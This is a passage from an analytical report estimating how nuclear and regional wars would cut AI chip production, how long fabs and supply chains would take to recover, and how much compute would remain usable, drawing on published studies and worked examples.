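3. They converted the destroyed share into lost output, using a curve that they had fitted to seven historical disruptions.

The third step matters because surviving factories also lose suppliers, power and transport. The curve is a power law, which has the form:

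lost output = *k* × (destroyed share)^*b*

The historical data determine the two constants, *k* and *b*. If *b* is less than 1, each additional loss does less harm than the one before. With *b* = 0.5, for example, doubling the destruction raises the lost output by about 41%.

Blouin and colleagues estimate that a war in which India and Pakistan each hit the other's cities with 85 warheads of 15 kilotons would cut industrial output by about 5% in India and 22% in Pakistan. For a US–Russia war, they model 2,030 Russian warheads of 100 to 800 kilotons striking the United States and find that American output would fall by about 58%. They assume the same 58% fall for Russia rather than modeling it separately. After adding the effects of lost trade, they estimate that world industrial output would fall by 20% or more.

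These attacks are heavier than those in the National Academies study. In the India–Pakistan case, Blouin and colleagues put all 170 warheads on cities, whereas the National Academies put only 20 of 150 in or next to cities. The National Academies' US–Russia war starts with about 500 shorter-range weapons used regionally, followed by 1,500 long-range ones. If the two sides fired equal numbers of the long-range weapons, about 750 would strike the United States, compared with 2,030 in the attack behind the 58% figure.

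An earlier version of the work gave a different global result, finding that a US–Russia war would destroy roughly 3% of the world's industrial capacity and cut world output by 24% (Jehn 2026, *End time economics*). The current abstract doesn't explain the revision, but its wording suggests that the result changed because the earlier figures apply the curve to the world as a whole, while the newer ones give a loss for each country and then add the spillover through trade.

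That choice alone can change the answer a great deal. If *b* is 0.5 and *k* is about 13.9, a 3% loss of capacity becomes a 24% loss of output. If the United States and Russia together have 20% of the world's industry, the destroyed 3% of world capacity is 15% of theirs. The same curve then gives a 54% fall in output for the two countries, which is only 11% of world output. For the global loss to exceed 20%, lost trade would have to account for the difference. The real constants may differ, but the example shows how national losses near 58% and a global loss near 20% could come from much the same damage as before. The newer global figure is also a minimum, so the revision does not show that the war would be less destructive.

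The newer version is more useful for chips because it separates the countries at war from the rest of the world. A 24% global loss, spread evenly, would cut output in Taiwan by the same share as in Texas. The curve also gives a rough way to adjust for a smaller attack. If 750 warheads destroyed 37% as much American industry as 2,030 would, and *b* were 0.5, output would fall by about 35% instead of 58%.

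### Whether the curve holds for chips

Seven cases are very few for a curve that has to cover a nuclear war. According to Jehn, they range from major hurricanes to the Second World War. But they offer some support for the idea that damage spreads, as do the 2011 floods in Thailand. The World Bank estimated that those floods reduced world industrial output by 2.5%, although Thailand accounted for less than 1% of the world economy. Thai factories made a large share of the world's hard drives and many car parts, so factories in other countries ran short of them.

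But a curve for general industry averages over thousands of products, most of which have several makers. Stoutland and colleagues note that when an industry is geographically concentrated, as oil refining is, even a small attack could eliminate its capacity. Taiwan has roughly 1% of the world's industrial output. With the example constants above, the curve gives a drop of about 14% in world output if all of Taiwan's industry is lost, while the output of AI chips would fall by something like 95%. For a war between India and Pakistan, the curve would overstate the loss of AI chips, because it gives a substantial loss of industry and AI chip production would barely change.

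A better approach is to estimate the chip stages separately and use the industrial curve only for the supplies they need. This adds a fourth term to the bottleneck rule:

output = the smallest of (logic, memory, packaging, supplies)

The next table applies the rule to a war in late 2026. The percentages are rough judgements of how much of the pre-war level would be available in the first year.

| War | Logic | Memory | Packaging | Supplies | AI chip output |
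|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's plants stop, with or without nuclear weapons | 10% | 90% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Limited nuclear use stops only South Korea's plants | 95% | 20% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| India–Pakistan war | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| General US–Russia war, Taiwan and South Korea spared | 90% | 95% | 95% | 42% | 42% |
| General US–China war | 5% | 50% | 2% | 40% | 2% |

The US–Russia row is the least certain. Its 42% assumes that supplies of American spare parts, chemicals and technical support would fall by 58%, like the rest of American industry. With the smaller attack, the limit would be about 65%. Asian chipmakers could do better than either figure by outbidding other customers and using up their stocks. They could also do much worse, because averages don't account for the loss of a single irreplaceable supplier. If the only factory making a part that fabs replace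 every few months were destroyed, output would eventually fall towards zero, however well other suppliers had survived. A range of 20% to 70% seems reasonable.

The US–China estimate is less sensitive to such details, because the world would have almost no new AI chips that year whether packaging is at 1% or 5%.

The table has no single row for limited nuclear use in East Asia because the effect depends on which plants stop. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that Taiwan's plants stop, a 10% chance that only South Korea's do, and a 40% chance that neither country's do and output stays at 90% of its pre-war level. The average output is about 40% of the pre-war level, but none of the three cases has an output close to that. It is better to estimate the delay for each case separately and then average the delays.

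### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere would cause little or no blast or fire on the ground, but it could damage electrical equipment over a very wide area. It produces an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy similar to a radio wave but far stronger. An EMP might produce thousands of volts in an antenna, compared with a thousandth of a volt from an ordinary radio signal, according to Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*. The pulse lasts a small fraction of a second, and its voltage typically rises a hundred times faster than lightning's.

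Experts disagree about how much damage an EMP attack would do. In 2008 a commission reported to the US Congress that such an attack could bring the American economy to a near-total standstill. In 2019 the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, found that one high-altitude explosion could black out several states but would probably not bring down the national grid. Utilities have an interest in the lower estimate because they would have to pay for much of any protection, but the institute's work was more recent and included tests of actual grid equipment.

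The National Academies study describes high-altitude attacks as a concern but leaves them out of its scenarios. In a 2015 report from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Frankel and colleagues argued that people have tended to underestimate the physical consequences of nuclear war and that nobody can yet assess all of them together. One of their four scenarios was a Chinese high-altitude EMP attack on naval forces. If that happened near Taiwan, the pulse could also reach the island's power grid and fabs, even if nobody attacked the island itself.

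EMP could therefore stop a fab while leaving its buildings and engineers unharmed. Restarting it might be quick if only the grid had failed. If the pulse had destroyed control electronics inside thousands of machines, repairs would require replacement chips when few fabs were making them. Blouin and colleagues leave EMP out of their 58% estimate and say it would make the disruption substantially worse. If EMP halved the remaining American industrial output, supplies in the US–Russia row would fall from 42% to 21%.

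### Lost trade and finance

Chipmakers also need shipping, payments and customers. The National Academies found that a nuclear war could disrupt supply chains, financial markets and communications, harming people far from the fighting. They gave no figure for the loss and explained that most economic models are built for gradual change and a return to balance between supply and demand, so they work poorly for a sudden collapse. Smoke from burning cities could add to the damage by cooling the climate and cutting harvests, but scientists disagree about how severe this nuclear winter would be.

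*Quantitative, Data-driven Network Model for Global Cascading Financial Failure* (Gajewski, Hinge and Denkenberger, 2025) gives a central estimate of $812 billion for the worldwide economic loss from an India–Pakistan war. In the model, a country that loses part of its economy passes some of the loss to its trading partners, who pass some of theirs on in turn. Gajewski and colleagues set the strength of this effect using the recession of 2007–2009. They assumed 57 million deaths and industrial losses of 1.5% in India and 8% in Pakistan, well below the current estimates from Blouin and colleagues. Under these assumptions, India initially loses 2.7% of its economy and Pakistan 11.6%.

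That is under 1% of the world's annual output, which suggests that an India–Pakistan war would have little effect on chip production through trade alone. The main risk would be to investment. AI spending depends on investors who expect large future profits, and a nuclear war anywhere could make them more cautious. TSMC's customers might then be unable to afford all the chips its fabs could make.

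The model is much less reliable for a larger war, in which no country can gain from the crisis or escape unharmed. A recession that left every factory standing is weak evidence about a war that destroys factories. National totals also don't show how badly a single industry would be damaged. Gajewski and colleagues cite a Bloomberg Economics estimate that a war between North and South Korea would cost the South 37.5% of its economy, but a loss of that size could occur whether its memory plants all survived or were all destroyed.

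In a US–Russia war, the loss of trade and finance might matter as much as the loss of supplies. The United States has received most of the world's AI chips, so Taiwan's fabs would lose their main market. Stoutland and colleagues note that many of the world's financial centres, including New York, London and Seoul, are in countries that have nuclear weapons or an ally that would use them on their behalf. If banks and payment systems failed, TSMC might have working machines but no way to pay its suppliers. Governments could take over the buying and selling, as they have in past wars, but they would probably put weapons and essential services ahead of AI research. The 42% in the table is an estimate of what the plants could make, and AI developers might receive much less.

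### A war fought over AI

In the wars described so far, any damage to AI's factories or data centres is incidental. A country might also go to war to stop a rival's AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the great powers already threaten one another in this way. It calls the situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed.

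Hendrycks and colleagues consider what happens if one country comes close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Its rivals have a reason to disable the project, because the country might lose control of the system and endanger every other country, or keep control and may be able to dominate them. A government that expects its rivals to do this has less reason to try building superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues describe responses escalating from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities, though they think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They argue that the result could be a stalemate that postpones superintelligence.

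A conflict that stayed at the lower levels would mainly damage existing compute and leave most chip production intact, so the losses would be made up much faster than if production stopped. In the earlier example, the stock would have grown from 15 million H100-equivalents to 37.5 million in a year, and stopping production left the world with 40% of the larger figure. If attackers instead destroyed a third of the original stock and production continued, the world would have 32.5 million, or 87%. Fabs might still suffer, since Hendrycks and colleagues list them among the things a rival's agents could tamper with.

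The world's total also wouldn't show how far the attacks set back the leading developer, because saboteurs would concentrate on its staff and largest data centres. That developer could lose years while others lost almost no time. After an ordinary war, the delay shrinks as workers rebuild, but a government that had gone to war to prevent superintelligence would have strong reason to attack the rebuilt data centres too. The delay would then depend less on construction times than on how long the threat of attack lasted.

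A war over Taiwan's political status could happen at any stage of AI development, whereas a war over AI would be most likely when a rival seemed close to a decisive advance, and so when advanced AI would have arrived soon without a war. Stopping a project one year from its goal could cause a long delay, but only if the attackers found and disabled all the compute it needed.

The weakest part of the idea is that governments can see a very large data centre from space but cannot easily tell whether it is training a dangerous system or answering customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose inspections, possibly by AI systems that would report violations without revealing company secrets. Algorithmic progress makes the problem harder because it reduces the number of chips a project needs, and fewer chips are easier to hide. If a project could move to smaller sites, destroying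 its main data centre might delay the project by months.

Attackers who could not find those smaller sites might attack the supply of new chips instead. Since most AI chips come from Taiwan, a campaign against one country's data centres could become a war over Taiwan, with the much larger losses shown in the first row of the table.

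## Estimating how long chip production would take to recover

Published estimates of how long the chip industry would need to recover from losing Taiwan range from under two years to several decades. Much of the disagreement arises because writers define recovery differently. Intel or Samsung could match TSMC's best process years before they could make as many chips as TSMC does. After processor output recovered, data centres might still lack memory or networking equipment.

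### What the published estimates measure

The shortest estimate is 20 months, which *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* takes from a report on how long other firms would need to catch up with TSMC. The post doesn't give the report's assumptions. If catching up means matching TSMC's technology, which a company can do with a single good production line, 20 months is plausible because Intel and Samsung already sell 2nm-class chips. A column on TechSpot argues that Intel already has the knowledge and equipment to make leading-edge chips and only lacks a way to make them profitably. A government could cover Intel's losses in an emergency, but new processes often lose money because many of the chips fail, and a subsidy would not immediately make more of them work.

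The same post quotes a much gloomier prediction from 2022, that the volume of world microprocessor production would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". The prediction is based on the assumptions that fabs in other countries depend on Taiwanese inputs, that replacing Taiwan's industry would cost trillions of dollars, and that the world would have to relearn much of what Taiwan's engineers know. It looks too pessimistic for a war confined to Taiwan. About 40% of leading-edge capacity is now elsewhere, and production could fall to early-2000s levels only if most of those fabs stopped too. A shortage of Taiwanese materials might stop them for a year or two, but 15 years is long enough to find or build other suppliers.

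Other estimates fall between these two or beyond them. Tom's Hardware reported a Taiwanese researcher's warning that an attack could halt iPhone production for about three years. Patel, Lee and Koch (2025) write in the SemiAnalysis study *TSMC Overseas Fabs* that restoring advanced logic production "from zero" would take decades. That estimate could apply if a war destroyed the industry in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, but production would not have to restart from zero if Intel and Samsung were spared.

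For AI, the most useful measure is the time until the world again makes as many AI chips per year as before the war. Reaching that level would take longer than matching TSMC's technology because it requires enough processors, memory and packaging.

### Building and equipping a new fab

New fabs typically take three to five years to build, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that chipmakers can expand capacity substantially in just under two years under normal conditions. Both figures can be right, because a company expanding an established site already has the staff, suppliers and permits that a company building on empty land would still need.

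TSMC's first Arizona fab is the best-documented recent case of a leading-edge fab on a new site. It took about four and a half years from announcement to volume production.

| Step | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and permits | May 2020 to April 2021 | 11 months |
| Construction, until the first machines arrived | April 2021 to December 2022 | 20 months |
| Installing machines and preparing staff, until the first test wafers | December 2022 to April 2024 | 16 months |
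| Raising output and yield, until volume production | April 2024 to late 2024 | About 7 months |

This peacetime project had more than 10,000 construction workers, but TSMC could not find enough skilled people to install the equipment and postponed full production from 2024 to 2025 (Fortune, 2024). It later recovered most of the lost time. American permits also take about twice as long as Taiwanese ones, according to Patel and colleagues. A government could waive permits after a war, but it could not quickly train skilled installers.

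TSMC's second Arizona fab shows that schedules can slip and that a company can get faster with experience. TSMC (2022) announced in December 2022 that construction had started and that production would begin in 2026. Focus Taiwan reported that the company later moved the date to 2028, then brought it forward after American customers asked it to hurry. In July 2026 Chen reported that machines would start arriving in the fourth quarter. If TSMC meets its current target of the third quarter of 2027, it will have taken about a year to get from the first machines to volume production, compared with nearly two years at the first fab.

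TSMC expects to build even faster in Taiwan. On its October 2026 earnings call, according to Zhang's (张) transcript, the company announced another 3nm fab in Tainan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028. That is at most 20 months after the announcement, although some preparation may have come earlier. Two years is therefore a reasonable minimum for a new leading-edge fab, and meeting it requires experienced builders, available machines and trained staff.

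Spending more would speed up recovery only up to a point. In *GATE*, the extra cost of rapid expansion rises with roughly the fourth power of the pace, so doubling the pace multiplies that cost by 16, compared with 4 for ordinary factories. Governments might pay that much after a war, but they would still have to wait for the machines to be made.

ASML sold between 40 and 55 EUV lithography machines in each year from 2022 to 2025, and roughly 300 in total by the end of that period. If half of those went to Taiwan, replacing them would take about three years of ASML's entire output. Restoring only the capacity needed for AI would take fewer machines, and governments could also take some from fabs that make phone chips. ASML could increase its output too, but only as fast as Zeiss could supply the mirrors.

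The chip shortage of 2020–2023 also suggests that recovery could be slow. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a sceptical forecast of AI progress, notes that the shortage hit carmakers hardest, although they account for only about a tenth of the chip market and mostly don't need leading-edge chips. Even so, it lasted for years, and Intel's chief executive expected it to continue into 2024. The shortage is limited evidence about an emergency, however, because chipmakers had little reason to build new fabs for cheap, older chips when demand might soon fall again. They would have much stronger reasons to replace lost AI chips.

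### Restarting a damaged fab

A fab that has lost power or some of its machines can recover much faster than a new one can be built. When a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck Taiwan in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its machines running again within ten hours. A 2016 earthquake in southern Taiwan disrupted the company's production more, delaying some deliveries by up to 50 days.

Renesas, a Japanese maker of chips for cars, has twice had to repair serious damage at its factory in Naka, north-east of Tokyo. The earthquake of March 2011 stopped production there for nearly three months, and supply did not return to its earlier level until the end of September. Carmakers and equipment suppliers sent workers to help with the repairs, which involved up to 2,500 people a day. In March 2021 a fire damaged part of the same factory. Renesas restarted the affected line after about a month and regained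 its earlier output after just over three months.

Some of the delay comes from the manufacturing process. A leading-edge wafer takes roughly 100 days to pass through a fab, so if an accident ruins all the unfinished wafers, the fab will deliver almost nothing for about three months after it restarts.

These cases suggest that a fab whose building and staff survive would recover in between a few days and about seven months. They are a good guide to a short blockade but a poor one to a war that damages many fabs at once, because Renesas could draw on helpers and spare parts from the rest of Japan and abroad while almost everyone else was still working. Suppose a war damaged 20 fabs, each needing six months of repairs, and there were only enough specialists to work on four at a time. The last fab would restart after two and a half years, even though no single repair took longer than Renesas's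 recovery in 2011.

### Why engineers may be scarcer than machines

TSMC, Samsung and Intel can buy the same lithography machine from ASML and still get different yields from it. A chipmaker records the settings for each of the hundreds of steps in its process, but engineers must constantly adjust them as machines wear and materials vary. With experience, they learn which faint patterns of defects indicate a worn part and which indicate a bad batch of chemicals. Much of this knowledge is unwritten, and no single person has all of it. Under a longstanding policy called "Copy Exactly", Intel reproduced successful fabs down to seemingly unimportant details because its engineers could not be sure which details mattered.

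The effect is largest for AI processors because of their size. A simple model of yield is:

share of working chips = *e*^(−area × defect density)

With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 90% of phone chips with an area of one square centimetre work, but only 45% of AI processors with an area of eight. If inexperienced staff let the defect density rise to 0.3, these yields fall to 74% and 9%, so a fab would lose under a fifth of its working phone chips and four-fifths of its working AI processors. Designers can reduce these losses by including spare circuits, so that a chip with a defect can still be sold.

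Early results from TSMC's first Arizona fab are somewhat reassuring, but they show only that its staff could copy a mature process. In October 2024 the head of TSMC's American business said that the fab's yield was about four percentage points higher than that of comparable fabs in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues point out that TSMC had already been running the process in Taiwan for more than two years. They add that most of Arizona's early chips measured about one square centimetre, while Nvidia's largest processors, which TSMC was making in Tainan, measured close to eight.

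TSMC had a harder time with its first American fab, WaferTech, which it founded in Washington state in 1996. The company took four years to get operations there to normal, and the fab's profit margins were still 20% to 25% lower than those of Taiwanese fabs making the same products.

A fab also relies on what its suppliers know. TSMC runs its own gas systems in Taiwan, but in Arizona it depends on an outside company, Linde. A failure at Linde's plant in 2025 sent impure gas into the fab and ruined millions of dollars' worth of wafers. TSMC's managers say that in Taiwan they can get anything they need within an hour, and the science park at Hsinchu alone has 189 chip companies. If a war scattered those companies, their engineers would be less useful even if they all survived.

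About 87% of TSMC's more than 83,000 employees work in Taiwan, which leaves roughly 11,000 elsewhere. If experienced staff could train enough newcomers to double that workforce every two years, it would take almost six years to get back to 83,000 and about four to reach half that. The two-year doubling time is only a guess, and some of the 11,000 work in China or in sales offices. Hiring in Arizona has been slow. By April 2024, nearly four years after announcing the project, TSMC had hired 2,200 of the more than 6,000 people it planned to employ there, according to the Phoenix Business Journal (2024). EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026) reports that the larger expansion now planned would support more than 21,000 permanent jobs.

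Newcomers can learn the work, though. Rapidus, founded in 2022 with no production experience, made its first 2nm test transistors less than two years after breaking ground in Hokkaido. It had help from IBM, which had developed the basic technology, and it could buy every machine it wanted. Volume production will be harder. Intel and Samsung also have thousands of engineers who know their own processes well. Losing Taiwan's engineers would therefore set back production with TSMC's methods much further than chipmaking in general. The scarcity of engineers would matter most if a war also reached South Korea and the United States.

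### Qualifying chips and restoring the rest of the chain

A working fab still has to make chips that customers can use. *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that one manufacturer's logic chips can't directly replace another's in a shortage. Nvidia would probably need 18 months to two years to adapt its designs to Intel's or Samsung's process and test them, although engineers could start before new fabs were finished.

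Memory needs testing too. Samsung finished developing a 12-layer version of its high-bandwidth memory in February 2024, but reportedly did not pass Nvidia's tests until September 2025. In an emergency, Nvidia might accept memory that ran slower or hotter than it wanted, but not memory that failed often, because one failure can interrupt a training run on thousands of chips.

AI clusters also contain many cheaper parts. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists switches, network adapters, optical connections and the older types of chip that manage power. Many factories can make these parts, so they would seldom be the bottleneck after a war confined to Taiwan. After a general war, however, a shortage of power chips could delay servers even when their processors were available.

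Since some of these steps can happen at the same time, adding them all up would overstate the delay. A better formula for a new fab is:

recovery time = planning + the longest of (construction, machine deliveries, staff training) + installation + raising the yield + final qualification

Suppose planning takes 3 months, after which construction (18 months), machine deliveries (24) and staff training (24) all start at once. Installation then takes 9 months, raising the yield 9 and final qualification 3. The total is 48 months (3 + 24 + 9 + 9 + 3). Finishing the building six months early would not shorten it, because the machines and trained staff would not be ready any sooner. If deliveries took 36 months, the total would rise to 60 months.

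### Rebuilding in a country that was itself attacked

All these cases come from countries with working power grids, banks and governments. The only substantial research on rebuilding after a nuclear attack comes from the Cold War, and Stoutland and colleagues review it. Between the 1950s and 1980s, researchers published more than 30 studies of the economic effects of nuclear war. Most concluded that the economy would eventually recover, but their estimates of how long recovery would take varied enormously.

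In 1973 the economists Dresch and Baum modelled a 500-megaton attack on the United States, with tens of thousands of times the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb. They found that national output could return to 80% of its pre-attack level within nine years. A 1987 literature review at Oak Ridge National Laboratory concluded that recovery from even a large attack could take just a few years.

Others were much more doubtful. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, studied an attack that destroyed about two-thirds of the country's oil refining. It judged that full recovery could not be calculated because existing models could not capture how industries depend on one another. A 1982 Cato Institute report suggested that recovery, if possible at all, would take several decades, "perhaps 40 or 50 years".

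The gloomiest results came from *Nuclear Crash*, a 1987 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its model allowed shortages in one industry to spread to others. In one scenario, an attack on the energy industry used less than 1% of the American arsenal of the time. The loss of fuel crippled transport, which cut off food and materials, and most of the population starved. The survivors lived at a "near-medieval" level for decades. An American defence official rejected the findings and said the country could recover from all-out nuclear war in two to four years.

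These estimates imply different rates of economic growth. If American output fell by 58%, as Blouin and colleagues estimate for a US–Russia war, it would have to grow by about 7.4% a year to reach 80% of its pre-war level in nine years. Full recovery in 45 years would require only 1.9% a year. Japan and West Germany both grew at more than 7% for long periods after the Second World War, so the faster rate is possible. But both countries had help from an undamaged United States and could export to it.

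Three assumptions account for most of the spread:

- **Whether industries can replace one another's output.** Studies that look mainly at total surviving capacity find a fast recovery. The MIT study found collapse because no amount of surviving steel or machinery could do the work of missing fuel.
- **Whether institutions survive.** Most of the optimistic studies assumed that property rights, courts, markets and the profit motive would keep working. Hill and Gardiner, who modelled social responses in 1979, found that surviving industry might not be enough if government failed. The Cato report expected mass loan defaults, unpaid wages and lost financial records.
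- **What counts as recovery.** Some studies measured national output, others industrial production or a functioning society. An economy could regain 80% of its output by making food, fuel, clothing and simple machines.

Stoutland and colleagues describe recovery as a race to restore production before surviving supplies run out. If farms run out of fuel before refineries reopen, the workers who would have rebuilt the refineries go hungry, and the country starts the next year worse off. Because a country that restores production in time can grow quickly, while one that doesn't can keep shrinking, a small difference in surviving supplies can produce a very large difference in recovery time.

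The pessimistic studies are the better guide to chip recovery, because chip production has bottlenecks like those in the MIT model. Even if Dresch and Baum were right about the whole economy, the United States could reach 80% of its prewar output without making any AI chips, because advanced fabs are a tiny share of national output.

Most of the Cold War studies treated the United States largely on its own, an important weakness that tends to make them too pessimistic about recovery. Countries that escaped attack could send machines, food and engineers, and could also rebuild the chip industry on their own territory without waiting for the United States to recover. However, modern industry relies on foreign suppliers and digital records far more than it did in the 1980s, and Stoutland and colleagues found no comprehensive new study that takes this into account.

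### A range for each war

The next table gives estimates of how long AI chip production would take to recover from a war in late 2026. Recovery means returning to the number of chips made in the year before the war, without making up for the growth that would have happened otherwise. Each range is a rough judgement with perhaps an 80% chance of containing the true recovery time.

| War | Years until half the pre-war output | Years until full pre-war output |
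|---|---|---|
| Short blockade of Taiwan, plants intact (counted from its end) | 0.25–1 | 0.5–2 |
| Taiwan's plants lost for good | 2–4 | 4–8 |
| Only South Korea's plants lost | 1–3 | 2–5 |
| India–Pakistan war | Output stays above half | 0–1 |
| General US–Russia war, Taiwan and South Korea spared | 0–4 | 3–12 |
| General US–China war, South Korea's plants survive | 4–10 | 7–20 |
| General US–China war, South Korea's plants lost too | 10–25 | 15–40, or never |

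If Taiwan's plants were lost for good, companies could probably replace the packaging lines, the first bottleneck, in two to three years. During that time, Nvidia could rework its designs so that Intel and Samsung could manufacture them. Existing fabs might then supply enough processors for half the earlier output.

Restoring full output would probably require new fabs, most of which would take at least four years. Taiwan has about 60% of the world's leading-edge capacity, and high-performance chips bring in 68% of TSMC's revenue. If revenue is a fair guide to capacity, Taiwan devotes about 41% of the world's leading-edge capacity (0.60 × 0.68) to these chips. The rest of the world has only about 40% in total, so fabs elsewhere could replace them only by giving up nearly all their phone and laptop chips. AI would require less than the full 41%, because some of it goes to ordinary server processors.

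South Korea's memory chips should be easier to replace. Micron could switch lines from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory, though this would cause a severe shortage of memory for computers and phones. The upper end of the range would apply if Micron struggled to raise its yield or had to wait for new fabs.

The low end of the US–Russia range assumes that Asian fabs hold enough American spare parts to last until Japanese and European suppliers learn to make them. The high end allows for a severe food crisis or the loss of an irreplaceable American supplier.

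The two US–China rows differ so much because Samsung's home fabs would be the largest surviving source of leading-edge experience. Without them, the world would be close to the "from zero" case that Patel and colleagues expect to take decades, rather than expanding a damaged industry. Rapidus, Intel's fab in Ireland and ASML's engineers might still provide a start, so the range begins at 15 years. It extends to "never" to allow for a lasting collapse like the one found in the MIT study.

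If the war came in 2030 or later, the new American fabs and packaging plants should shorten the recovery from losing Taiwan. But AI chip output will probably be several times higher by then, and if Taiwan still made most of it, the same number of new fabs would restore a smaller share of the total.

### Whether AI could shorten the recovery

AI tools could help most with the design and analysis parts of recovery. They could help adapt a chip design to another company's manufacturing process, search production data for the cause of defects, and train new technicians. They could also help a surviving supplier work out how to make a part it used to buy.

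In the 48-month example, planning, raising the yield and final qualification take 15 months. If AI halved all three, recovery would take 40.5 months, about 16% less. Halving the time needed to train staff would save nothing more if the machines still took 24 months to arrive. To shorten that wait, AI would have to help ASML, Zeiss and their many suppliers produce more, which involves physical work as well as design.

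Processing a wafer takes about 100 days, so engineers can complete only three or four full tests in a row each year. AI could save more time than this limit suggests, because it could choose better tests and run more of them in parallel, and engineers can check some steps without finishing the whole wafer. Very capable AI with plentiful robots might also cut years from construction and equipment manufacture, but making the robots would itself require chips and factories.

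AI would be least able to supply the knowledge that is hardest to replace. TSMC keeps its production data secret, and a model cannot use records that it was not trained on or given, or that were destroyed with the fab. Copies kept in Arizona or Japan would make AI much more useful after a war that destroyed the Taiwanese plants. Even with good records, a model would have to rediscover whatever the engineers never wrote down.

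For a war confined to Taiwan, it seems reasonable to estimate that AI would shorten the recovery by 10% to 25%, or about seven to 18 months if it would otherwise take six years. AI could save more time after a later war if it keeps improving. It could save almost none after a general war, since the models would need data centres and electricity that might no longer exist.

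## Estimating what AI developers could do with the chips they have left

A war that closed Taiwan's fabs would leave most of the world's AI chips running, because most of them are in the United States. Developers would have to work for several years with roughly the chips they had when production stopped. Their progress would depend partly on how long those chips last, but mostly on how much AI can improve without new ones.

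### The size, age and location of the stock

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million were probably running, since chips take around three months to install. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, the total would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. That growth was slower than the average since 2022, which Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* put at 3.3-fold a year.

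The stock of AI chips has been more than doubling every year, so more than half of it is less than a year old. Stopping production therefore sets the supply back further than destroying a large part of the existing stock. Suppose a war destroyed half of the 50 million chips but left the fabs working. The stock would fall to 25 million, its level about nine months earlier. A year later it would be 100 million instead of 125 million, or about three months behind. If the war instead destroyed no chips but stopped production for that year, the stock would still be 50 million, a full year behind.

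The United States has accounted for 72% of new compute since 2022 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language news report on Epoch AI's data. China has about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the compute, because many of its chips are less powerful.

That leaves about 18% for all other countries, or 9 million H100-equivalents out of 50 million. The whole world had fewer than 7 million at the end of 2024. So even if a war between the United States and China disabled every AI chip in both countries, the other countries would have more compute than the whole world had two years earlier.

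The chips are spread over many buildings. Colossus 2, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, has about 2% of the total, and the large sites that Epoch AI tracks held about a quarter of the world's compute in March 2026. Ownership is much more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025.

### How quickly the stock would wear out

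The best-known figures on chip failures come from Meta, which trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days the company recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. Faulty processors and memory caused 220 of them. If each of those faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9% of these chips a year at that rate. The true loss was probably smaller, because some chips work again after a restart or repair.

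Failures from age are harder to predict. AI chips generally last several years, but Epoch AI notes that the exact figure is controversial. The table compares two simple assumptions about these failures for a stock of chips that had been growing 2.5-fold a year before production stopped.

| Years without new chips | Left if every chip lasts exactly five years | Left if 9% fail each year |
|---|---|---|
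| 1 | 97% | 91% |
| 2 | 94% | 83% |
| 3 | 84% | 75% |
| 4 | 60% | 69% |
| 5 | 0% | 62% |

Under either assumption about service life, at least three-quarters of the chips would still work after three years, because so many were new when production stopped. After that, the share still working would depend heavily on which assumption is right. If Taiwan's plants were lost for good, AI chip production might take four to eight years to recover fully, long enough for chip failures from aging to become a serious problem.

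Even a small amount of new production would offset some of the chip failures. Before the war, a year's output equaled 60% of the stock, so replacing annual losses of 9% of the stock would take 15% of that output. In the first year after losing Taiwan, output would be about 5% of its earlier level, which would replace about a third of the chips that fail.

A server can also fail because of a cheap part such as a fan, a power supply or an optical cable. Operators could take parts from broken servers, but this would work less well with the newest machines. Nvidia's current racks link 72 processors with shared cooling and network equipment, so one coolant leak can stop dozens of working chips.

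Electricity would be a bigger problem than worn-out parts if the war reached the United States. Epoch AI counted 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and those chips alone could draw more than 10 gigawatts. A data centre needs roughly twice as much power as its chips, so the total could exceed 20 gigawatts. One gigawatt supplies about a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A government with a damaged grid would have to choose between powering AI and powering hospitals, water pumps and millions of homes.

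Operators short of power could limit the loss of computing capacity by switching off their oldest chips first, since newer ones do more work for each watt. They could also run chips slightly below full speed, which usually cuts power use by a larger percentage than it cuts output. Backup generators would help only briefly, because most sites store fuel for a few days at most. Cooling would also have to keep working, or the chips would shut down within minutes.

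Damaged network links would affect training more than the use of finished models. A copy of a model can run on a few servers, but a large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. Damage to long-distance cables could also hinder researchers, who usually work far from the data centres they use.

Working chips could still be unavailable to AI developers. Armed forces might want them for intelligence analysis or cyberattacks, and civilian agencies might need them to plan food deliveries. A government could also seize whole data centres for its own AI project.

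A forecaster can combine these losses by multiplication:

usable compute = stock × share intact × share with power and connections × share left to AI developers

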